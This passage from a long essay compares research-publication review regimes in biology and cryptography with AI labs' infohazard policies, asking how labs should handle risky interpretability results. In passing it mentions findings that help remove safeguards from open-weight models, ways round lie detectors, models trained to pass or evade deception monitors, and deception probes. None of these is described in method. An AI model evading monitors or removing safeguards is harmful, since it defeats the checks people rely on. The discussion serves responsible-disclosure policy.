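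Much of biology could help somebody do harm eventually, so officials narrowed the policy with two lists. A project needed review if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and if researchers could expect it to have at least one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or the protection a vaccine gives
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
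- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Under a companion policy from 2014, a committee at the researchers' own institution decided whether such a project met the definition. If it did, the institution agreed with the funding agency on a plan to reduce the risk. The plan could include how the researchers would share their results.

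A May 2024 policy has since extended review to many more pathogens and listed nine effects. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had. The order defined that research by almost the same seven effects as in 2012. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so a lab that wants to borrow from the American rules should check which version now applies.

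An AI lab could write its own list. For example, it could require a full review of any interpretability paper likely to help people remove safeguards from open-weight models, help a model evade a monitor, or make training cheaper. The refusal paper would have met the first condition.

The induction-heads paper would probably have met none of the three criteria, because designers found a use for it only later. Biologists can write a useful list because they have learned from long experience of disease which changes make a pathogen more dangerous. Nobody has comparable experience to judge which insights into neural networks lead to more capable ones.

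The same paper would pass under the 2012 definition because of the word "directly", since H3's designers had to add several ideas of their own. The lab could add "a general insight into how networks learn" to its list, but this would catch most foundational work in the field, including harmless work, and reviewers would again have to judge each paper individually. A list is more useful for misuse, because the lab can name the outcome it fears.

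### The bird flu papers

A biologist whose experiment is on the list still has to decide what to publish. The best-known case concerns H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but by 2011 more than half of the people known to have caught it had died.

That year two teams found that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam started from an H5N1 virus, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu. In both cases a few mutations were enough. This suggested that H5N1 might become able to cause a human pandemic, which some experts had doubted. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

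In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Health officials watching for dangerous strains had good reason to see those details, but nobody had a workable system for choosing who would get them or for stopping them from spreading further. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment, and the pause lasted about a year.

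The board looked at revised versions of both papers in March 2012 and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. The board said that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that new evidence showed how knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance. Fouchier had also made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

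Dutch officials also objected to publication and required Fouchier to apply for an export licence, which they later granted (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020, *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*). Erasmus MC challenged in court the government's power to require a licence for a scientific paper. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether the government had that power.

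The board became involved after the US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects, the experiments were complete, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. By then the board could affect only how the results spread. This supports Stephen Casper's suggestion that researchers should consider the risk before they do the work, at least when they can tell what they are trying to make. Fouchier's team could anticipate the dangerous result because it set out to learn whether H5N1 could become airborne. A team that studies superposition can't predict its result nearly as well.

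The case also shows that a lab should decide how to share details before it cuts them from a paper. If the team with the deception probe removed its example lies, it would need to know which researchers could have them, who would check the applicants and what recipients could pass on. The team could also offer structured access to the examples, an option the flu researchers lacked.

After months of work on a single case, two-thirds of the board supported publishing Fouchier's paper and a third opposed it. So experts can still disagree even when they take far more time than the reviewers in TASTE. Biologists at least agree that a deadly, easily spread flu would be a disaster, while reviewers of a capability insight may disagree about whether faster progress is harmful at all.

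### What happened when cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA

In the 1970s, academics began making important discoveries in cryptography, a field governments had dominated. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, worried that published research would make its work harder. Its director, Bobby Inman, wanted the agency to see papers before publication.

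In 1981, a group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send their drafts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold a paper. An advisory committee would consider disputes, and authors would remain free to refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had put a secrecy order on one of his patent applications in 1978 and lifted it after protests.

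Some researchers took part in the NSA's review scheme and others ignored it. The agency seldom objected to what it saw, so the scheme did little harm to open research, but it also gave the agency little control. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. But copies had already gone to reviewers, and the programmer John Gilmore obtained one and posted it online. Strong encryption spread around the world in the following decade.

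A voluntary review could give an AI lab advice that its own staff can't. The NSA knew things about codebreaking that academics did not, just as an outside biosecurity expert may notice a misuse that an interpretability team would miss. But the agency often couldn't explain an objection without revealing what it knew, which left authors to take its word for it. It also had a stake in the outcome, because it could read foreign messages more easily when their senders used weak codes. A company that reviews its own research has a commercial stake in the outcome, so outsiders have a similar reason to want an explanation.

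A review that authors can ignore works best when few people can make the discovery and most of them cooperate. Such a review is less promising for interpretability because people at many universities and companies can study open-weight models.

### HAWK

Cryptographers faced these questions again in 2026, when AI models became good at finding mathematical weaknesses. On 28 July Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or created a file. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two years of expert review.

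Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The attack uses a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, which the model found, to speed up the search for a secret key. For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double HAWK's key size to restore the security they had promised.

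Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. In July it published the full method with demonstration code and informed NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic thanked the HAWK team for helping verify the attack. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the day after the announcement. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the proposed repairs would have made HAWK too large or too slow to compete.

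Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, so Anthropic could publish the attack in full without putting anyone at risk. Outsiders could also check the result by running the demonstration code. At the same time, Anthropic published an attack on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, which two of its researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident was correct. A reviewer has to allow for such delays, because a lab should make sure a danger is real before warning people about it.

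Interpretability researchers could treat proposed safeguards in the same way. If a team finds a way round a new lie detector before any developer relies on it, the team can tell the inventors, let them check the attack and then publish everything. Developers would lose only the option of using a detector that didn't work. The choice is harder when the detector is already in use. Anthropic acknowledged the equivalent problem in July, when it wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and called for advice from academia, government and industry.

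### The weaknesses that labs kept secret

The labs were soon dealing with weaknesses in cryptography in actual use. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told US officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

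In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to do such work, in close coordination with the NSA. The request went further than the 1981 scheme, under which the agency asked to see papers that researchers had already written.

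On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

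| | HAWK | The weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| In use? | No, only a candidate standard | Yes, in parts of the internet |
| Who heard first | The designers, then government and industry | The US government |
| Remedy | Withdraw the design | Move to the new standards |
| What the labs published | The method and working code | The existence of weaknesses, but not the methods |

The statement did not announce a pause. The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times wrote that this appeared to confirm testing was continuing, while VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused. Hindustan Times' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) then reported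 that the agency was considering restrictions.

Both sides have a reasonable argument. If adversaries will find the weaknesses anyway, stopping the research mostly deprives defenders of a warning. But intelligence officials told VandeHei they feared China could steal the labs' work, and if that happened, the research might give an adversary a discovery it would otherwise have had to make itself. Withholding a result, including a breakthrough on superposition, protects people only if the lab can keep it secure.

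Outsiders can't check the labs' account while the methods are secret, but it has some independent support. Heise quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as calling the discovery new and valid. An AI lab that withholds an interpretability result could similarly let a qualified outside body examine it and confirm that it exists and that the lab has described it fairly.

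The labs could warn people without revealing the weaknesses because a remedy already existed. In 2024 NIST had finished three of the new standards, which rely on different mathematics. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, on 2 December the NSA urged agencies that work with national security systems to move to methods like these, and to isolate and monitor any systems they couldn't upgrade immediately. An engineer can follow that advice without knowing what the labs found.

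Even so, the remedy is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected moving their own systems to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Spies may also have stored encrypted messages to read later, and no upgrade can protect those copies.

There may be no remedy to recommend for a capability insight. If a lab discovered how to cut the cost of training AI models by 90%, it could warn the government that AI progress might speed up. Officials might use the warning to prepare, but they couldn't recommend a patch to the public that would undo the effect.

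### Telling the person who can fix it

Coordinated disclosure is security researchers' standard procedure for handling software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainers confirm the flaw, then write and distribute a fix. The finder then publishes the details so that other people can learn from the mistake and check the fix. Finders often set a deadline, because a company that knows a flaw will stay secret has less reason to fix it quickly. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days.

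Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosing a software flaw usually improves security. A patch can remove the flaw completely, and software often updates itself over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since new flaws keep appearing in software and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. If the finder said nothing, users might remain exposed without knowing it.

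Labs can't assume that review practices from these fields will suit AI research. OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who replicated the model, criticized the delay, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month to publish, while OpenAI was taking several. But a month is often long enough for a software company to patch a flaw, and no similar fix could stop people from believing GPT-2's fake text.

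One of their examples from outside AI is closer to the refusal finding. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The owner could prevent this only by giving up master keys, which is expensive and inconvenient. A private warning to lock manufacturers would have helped them design better locks, but locks already installed would have stayed vulnerable.

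A warning about the refusal finding would likewise have come too late for models that people had already downloaded. But coordinated disclosure works well when an interpretability team finds a way round the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own servers. The company can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the change at once. Coordinated disclosure also works well for a fault in a probe that several labs use to detect deception. The finder could tell those labs first and agree a publication date that gives them time to train a replacement.

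Even for ordinary software, AI is making it harder to follow the procedure of telling the right company about a flaw first. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own products. Dudley (2026) reports that the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws that month in SharePoint, a Microsoft collaboration product, and that Microsoft's engineers couldn't patch flaws as fast as the model found them. Telling a company first helps less if it has hundreds of other urgent warnings. A team that sends an AI developer an interpretability finding should therefore ask how long a fix will take and be willing to rank its findings by urgency.

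Governments have tried to help with coordination. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on setting up disclosure programmes, written with the NSA and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The US government also started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on flaws that AI finds. Experts said officials had promised too much, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

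AI developers can copy the useful parts of these reviews without waiting for a government to act. They could publish an address for reports about model internals, say how quickly they will reply and promise not to block publication indefinitely. Outside researchers would then know whom to tell when they found a weakness in a particular model.

An address for privately warning developers would be little use to someone with an insight like the one in the induction heads paper. That paper described no fault, so developers had nothing to repair. The worry was that developers would use the insight to build more capable models, and an early private warning would have given them a head start.

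## What do AI labs' own review rules say?

A team that makes a discovery like induction heads has no developer to warn, so its lab must decide who should know. Two small AI safety organisations have published rules for making this decision. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces an internal document almost in full, and Apollo Research set out a similar policy in its early days.

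The largest developers have disclosed much less. Anthropic described its procedure in a few sentences in 2023. Most of what outsiders know about Google DeepMind's rules comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, summarised in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any rules for reviewing its own research.

| | Conjecture | Apollo Research | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, as reported |
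|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Faster progress towards very capable AI | Misuse and faster AI progress | Faster AI progress | Help to competitors, exposure of product weaknesses |
| Starting status | Secret if the project could conceivably advance capabilities | Secret for every project | No fixed status | Six-month embargo on some papers |
| Who has to make the case | At first, whoever opposes secrecy; later, whoever wants a change | Whoever wants to share more | Not stated | The researchers |
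| Who decides | Project members, a coordinator and outside advisers | The director | Not stated | Several members of staff |
| Route to wider release | From secret to private to public, with agreement at each step | Access widens in small steps | Formal review for difficult cases | Internal review, then sometimes a wait |

### Which harms count

Conjecture's policy covers only information that speeds up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It explicitly excludes damage to Conjecture's reputation. One of its examples is leaking code, a technique or a theory that helps networks train faster. Another is revealing that Conjecture uses, or is interested in, a faster training method that somebody else has published. The company feared that this would draw attention to the method, a risk much like the attention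 hazards that Ovadya and Whittlestone described.

Under this policy, the imagined paper on superposition would start out secret because it might make training cheaper. The policy would not cover the refusal finding, which helps people misuse models but does not help them train better ones.

Apollo Research was concerned that bad actors might exploit what it learned about dangerous capabilities, and that fundamental insights into how AI works might speed up progress without improving safety in proportion. The second concern is also Hobbhahn and Chan's main worry about publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's director when it published the policy, drafted it with a colleague, Dan Braun.

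Neither organisation mentioned the risk that other developers might train their models to pass a published lie detector. The omission is odd for Apollo, which set out to audit leading models for deception. Apollo's other rules would let it keep a detector secret, but a reviewer who considered only the two listed harms might see no reason to do so.

### Secret by default

Conjecture labels information secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know secret information, while private information can be shared with a group, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another alignment organisation. Apollo uses the same three labels, but its private level always includes all of its employees.

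At Conjecture, anyone can ask for a new project to start as secret. The infohazard coordinator, Connor Leahy, who led the company, must accept the request unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept straight away. Conjecture also tells staff to make a project secret from the start if it could conceivably lead to progress in AI capabilities. Apollo went further and made every new project secret.

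A lab's default matters most when reviewers can't agree, which may be often. In the TASTE study, experts who judged research proposals agreed only slightly more often than chance. Apollo Research promised to err on the side of caution in unclear cases, so a paper that divided its reviewers would probably stay secret. A lab that publishes unless somebody shows a danger would release the same paper.

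The cautious default suits a decision that nobody can reverse, but it can keep a harmless result secret just because a busy team never gets round to arguing for its release. Apollo tried to counter this by assessing each project at every stage and actively trying to publish whatever it deemed safe. Conjecture reviews its policy every quarter. Project leaders then check that their lists of who knows what are up to date, but they don't have to reconsider whether each project still needs to be secret.

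Conjecture accepted that it would keep some harmless information secret. Ideas are hard to track individually, so it usually restricts whole projects or collections of code. It also acknowledged that researchers work better when they can ask many people questions, and that secrecy can lead two teams to do the same work.

### Why Conjecture limits who knows

The main reason for these restrictions is that secrets are more likely to leak when more people know them. If each person independently has a probability p of keeping every secret, the chance that all n people keep them is pⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people, and the rows below for smaller groups use the same formula.

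| People who know | If each is 99% reliable | If each is 95% reliable | If each is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

If each person is 95% reliable, a secret shared with all 30 employees of a company will probably leak, while one shared with a team of five probably won't. Nobody has measured how reliable AI researchers are, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the risk grows as more people are told. Leaks may also cluster, for example if one unclear instruction misleads several people, which would make the chance that nobody leaks higher than the formula suggests. But Conjecture points out that secrets get harder to keep as they get older and more numerous.

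Consulting more people in a safety review also raises the risk that a dangerous result will leak. If five people know a result and each is 95% likely to keep it secret, consulting four more who are equally reliable lowers the chance that it stays secret from 77% to 63%.

Each of Conjecture's secret projects has a document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. Anyone on the project can propose adding a person, but the other members can object, and the coordinator makes the final decision. Staff may tell colleagues only that they work on something secret. If somebody asks directly whether they are hiding something, they should admit that they are following an infohazard policy and explain why it exists.

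By default, staff share secret and private information by talking rather than writing. This leaves fewer records that could leak, but it also makes it harder to check later why the company withheld a result.

At Conjecture, anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, including senior leaders. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, or the next person in line does if the coordinator is the suspect. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that staff would report them quickly.

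These rules are meant for accidents. Conjecture left protection against spies to later policies.

### Who can approve a wider release

Under Conjecture's policy, every project member and the coordinator must agree before a project moves from secret to private. Publication requires the agreement of every member and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it released the policy, and was considering alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

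Requiring unanimous approval gives each member a veto. Suppose a project has five members, and each has a 90% chance of approving a harmless paper and a 30% chance of approving a dangerous one. If they judge independently, the rule would block about 99.8% of dangerous papers, but also about 41% of harmless ones.

Project members are unlikely to judge independently, because they have worked together and would all benefit from publishing. If the whole team has persuaded itself to release something dangerous, five votes offer little more protection than one. Outsiders have less to gain from the paper, so their votes are a better check.

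Apollo Research's director decides by default, after consulting the people who proposed the project and, optionally, a member of the security team. This is quicker than Conjecture's procedure but relies heavily on one person's judgement. Apollo said it might later give trusted outsiders a say. It also planned to widen access gradually, so a result might go to a few colleagues, then to all staff and some outside researchers, and only then to the public. If someone notices a danger along the way, the director can stop the result from being shared more widely.

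Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) kept the main features of this policy. Apollo still shares each project as widely as its benefits and risks justify, starts every project at the most restricted level and expects whoever wants to share it to make the case. Apollo also says it redacts sensitive information from its publications.

The newer statement doesn't name the three levels, specify the harms or say who decides. It also leaves out the promise to actively try to publish what is safe. Apollo linked to its "previous" policy without explaining which parts still apply, so outsiders can't be sure that the director still makes the final decision.

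Readers also can't tell why a passage was redacted. Apollo tests models for AI companies, which generally pay it for the work, and its early policy stressed how much a leak of their trade secrets could hurt them. Apollo might cut a passage from a paper to protect the public from a dangerous detail or to protect a client from its competitors. It refuses work where its pay depends on the outcome, which makes it harder for a client to buy a favourable result but doesn't explain the redactions. Apollo could fix this by stating whether it made each cut for safety or client confidentiality.

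### What Anthropic keeps to itself

In 2023 a reader of an Anthropic post about AI safety noticed that the Hyena paper drew on Anthropic's work, and asked whether the company should keep more of its interpretability research private. Chris Olah replied that Anthropic doesn't assume that any area of research is safe to publish. He said it weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. He didn't think it would be responsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe.

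The reply shows that interpretability gets no automatic exemption, but it leaves out most of what an outsider would need to assess the procedure. Olah didn't explain what makes a case difficult, who carries out the formal review or what happens if the benefit and the risk look about equal. He mentioned only the risk of acceleration, but Anthropic evidently considers other harms too, since in December 2026 it withheld its methods for attacking cryptography then in use.

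Anthropic has a good reason to keep some of its criteria secret, because a list of topics it considers dangerous would show other people where to look. It could still describe the rest of the procedure, including who sits on its formal review, and say how many papers it holds back each year, without giving away a dangerous idea. Conjecture explained who has to agree to a release without revealing any of its projects.

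Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its criteria since 2023, and later accounts come from individual staff. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, a prominent employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher said that staff were very free to publish, though teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. On this account, some results stay private because nobody has time to finish the paper.

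Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, described a simpler rule at Anthropic. As he understood it, the company publishes its safety research because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, but keeps the training of its best models and the design of its products private. Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, was about to join Anthropic from Google DeepMind after more than 20 hours of conversations with people there. He admitted that the company had given him assurances that other people might not get.

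Carlini's version works for the imagined deception probe, which is plainly safety research. It is unclear how it applies to the superposition paper, which a safety team would have written but other companies might use to train better models. Anthropic could hold that paper back under the case-by-case weighing that Olah described.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to Nolan, the company wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. The changes made it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in its products.

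The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind didn't allow some papers to be published at all. The company responded that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

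The reported motive is commercial, but an embargo like this can still slow the spread of a capability insight. If DeepMind held back a cheaper way to train models, other companies would go without it for six months unless they found it themselves. But Google could use it immediately, so the public would get only part of the protection that real secrecy might offer.

Delaying a paper about a product's weaknesses is harder to defend on safety grounds unless somebody is using the time to produce a fix. A company that wants to protect the product's reputation has a reason to delay the paper even when nobody is working on a fix.

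DeepMind's public statements don't make clear whether safety research is exempt. Carlini, writing a month before the Financial Times report, said that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the previous several years. He had published his work on security and privacy only by forcing it through, regardless of the rules. He kept the details of his complaints private, but his experience is evidence against a full exemption for research on the flaws of AI models.

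DeepMind's safety team gives a more favourable picture. In early 2025 it conceded that there were sometimes bureaucratic attempts to block things for silly reasons, but said that any one researcher rarely faced this and that the team escalated important cases. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that the team's 2025 answers to people's reservations mostly still held. They also listed recent safety work the company had published, including a long plan for controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. Both statements appeared in job advertisements, so the team had a reason to sound positive.

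Gemma Scope 2 is stronger evidence, because DeepMind released it eight months after the reports of stricter rules. But those tools were for open-weight models, and a paper that exposed a fault in Gemini, Google's main commercial model, might be harder to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that former researchers thought DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that made Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals. An interpretability paper's subject may therefore matter more in review than whether a safety team wrote it.

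Outsiders lose useful research when a leading lab publishes less. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold as readily under its new rules. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and biologists use it to look for new drugs.

The lab may also lose researchers. Zeki Data, a company that tracks the AI workforce, found that DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In the most recent 12 months, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But current and former staff also blamed generous offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone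 public, so it's unclear how much the rules contributed.

### OpenAI's missing rules

OpenAI has published policies on related subjects. When outside organisations assess its models, it supports them in publishing their work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review", but neither check establishes whether a result would be dangerous if misused. OpenAI (2026) also released a policy that protects employees who raise concerns about safety, the law or company rules. An employee could use it to object to a release, but it can't replace a procedure for deciding which research to publish.

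Staff accounts of how much safety work OpenAI publishes in practice differ. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, who wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI didn't publish most of its safety work and should do more to get it out. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They may have had different work in mind, since French-Owen described safety work that focused more on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm.

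Gao added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who has left the company, said that he had met resistance on a few projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that the process had got worse over several years and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

That last obstacle would matter for interpretability. A team that finds a sign of deception inside a model may not know how to remove the deception. Other labs would still benefit from knowing what to look for in their own models, but a company might prefer to wait for a remedy before publishing, because the finding would make its model look bad.

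### Safety or commercial advantage?

DeepMind's reported embargo is the clearest commercial rule, and Conjecture's policy looks like the clearest attempt to protect the public. Yet two of Conjecture's examples involve hiding that it uses, or wants to use, faster training methods. The policy restricts spreading such methods but doesn't forbid using them, so keeping them secret could also protect a commercial lead, whatever Conjecture intended.

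The same ambiguity affects any result that would help competitors build better models. A lab can honestly describe such a result as too risky to publish and then use it in its own training. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls it "safety hoarding" when a company withholds important safety research for commercial reasons. A company might do this to gain a reputation as the only safe lab, or to have a head start if regulators tighten the rules. It might also hide a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it.

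The post's author is confident that leading labs withhold some safety research but much less sure why. Lack of time and the small size of many improvements probably explain most of it, in the author's view. Counting unpublished papers wouldn't reveal the labs' reasons, even if outsiders could do it. A lab's own use of a result it withheld as too dangerous to share would be better evidence, since it would suggest that commercial advantage played some part in the decision.

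Self-driving car companies have treated safety knowledge this way. The post describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw knowledge of how to make the cars safe as a competitive advantage. This doesn't show that AI labs do the same, but they face similar incentives. In AI more broadly, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that companies now keep private some research they might once have shared, and that this slows the exchange of ideas.

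Labs can also share results with each other without publishing them. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capabilities. Such sharing might suit a result that would help other labs protect their models but would also help attackers.

The full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear how binding it is. The public description doesn't mention sharing methods for making models safer. A company might therefore have to tell the others about a dangerous new ability in its model, but not about the lie detector it used to find that ability.

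## How should a review treat a result that helps both safety and capability?

Most of these rules work best for a result with one main use. A lab can publish the imagined deception probe because it mainly helps safety, or hold back a trick for faster training because it mainly helps capabilities. The imagined paper on superposition might help both a great deal, and some researchers expect every important interpretability result to do the same.

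### Do the two kinds of value rise together?

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that a result's potential to advance capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, since better tools give people more insight for either purpose. Lucius thought that people who understood models well enough to detect deception would probably also know how to build much better ones.

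One reader of the post imagined a tool that explained the play of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, so clearly that a programmer could write the same program by hand, without a neural network. The reader expected a tool that good to bring large capability gains, but also thought serious progress on alignment required one. The reader thought much weaker tools were probably safe to publish but wouldn't help alignment much.

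If that is right, a reviewer can't simply sort results into safe and unsafe. That would work for minor papers, but any result that could make a large difference to safety would be classified as unsafe.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes a technique meant to help both safety and capability. A model learns everything its training examples contain, so if it trains on maths solutions written in pirate slang, it gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses SAE features to see what a model is about to learn from each example, and wants to let developers keep the maths and discard the slang. Blocking the pirate features fails because the model still learns the slang another way, but the company says other algorithms work. It expects the approach to give developers more control over a model's values and let models learn from fewer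 examples. The same algorithm would provide both benefits, so a reviewer could hardly release one without the other.

Hobbhahn had earlier given reasons to think that interpretability helps safety more than capability. In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), he argued that a good tool helps alignment immediately because developers can act on what they see, for instance by switching off a dangerous model. To raise capabilities, someone still has to invent an improvement. Capabilities researchers can also make progress without understanding their models, by trying things and keeping whatever raises the score, but he saw no way to align advanced AI without that understanding.

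He allowed for exceptions, such as knowledge that lets developers improve a model without learning why the improvement works. He compared this to scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it. As Mckernon and Shovelain point out, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found a new pattern in these laws, which the company used to train a model that outperformed its competitors.

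Safety's advantage may also shrink. A commenter on another post noted that most advances had come from tinkering with designs, which gets more expensive as models grow. Developers who can no longer afford to try everything may look to interpretability for ideas.

Even a perfect correlation between results' safety benefits and capability harms wouldn't settle whether to publish. If every result did twice as much good as harm, a lab should publish all of them, and the biggest would be the most valuable. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends asking how much a technique speeds up AI relative to how much it improves the chance of aligning it. The post applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. It objects that RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment that sells products, but not much with the kind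 that would stop a superintelligent AI from killing everyone. It also warns that people who join AI companies to work on alignment often settle for a ratio just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. A team that wants to justify its work may also be too generous when it estimates its own ratio.

### Publish nearly everything

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several people in the alignment field what they would do. Richard, who gave only a first name, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He put the risk low on the list of things to worry about, and suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule rather than estimating consequences. In a more recent survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) listed malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability but still released code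 that reproduces key findings.

The record so far supports Richard, since few capability gains have clearly depended on interpretability. But he qualified his claim with "almost". If a few results cause most of the harm, a reviewer needs to recognise them, and Richard didn't say how. A reader of the post asked what people would do with a tool that explained every mechanism in a network in terms anyone could understand. One person replied that the case was unclear, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up other interpretability research, and this tool would have nearly completed that research.

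*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) raises a broader objection. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, and the post questions how much the more inspiring purpose motivated the Apollo scientists. It suggests that interpretability researchers may be in a similar position, because companies will use their work to find inefficiencies in models and build stronger products. It recommends that researchers ask who will cite their work rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it. One commenter replied that the most important intuitions behind capability advances seemed to come from elsewhere, but admitted that this was very hard to trace.

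### Choose better projects

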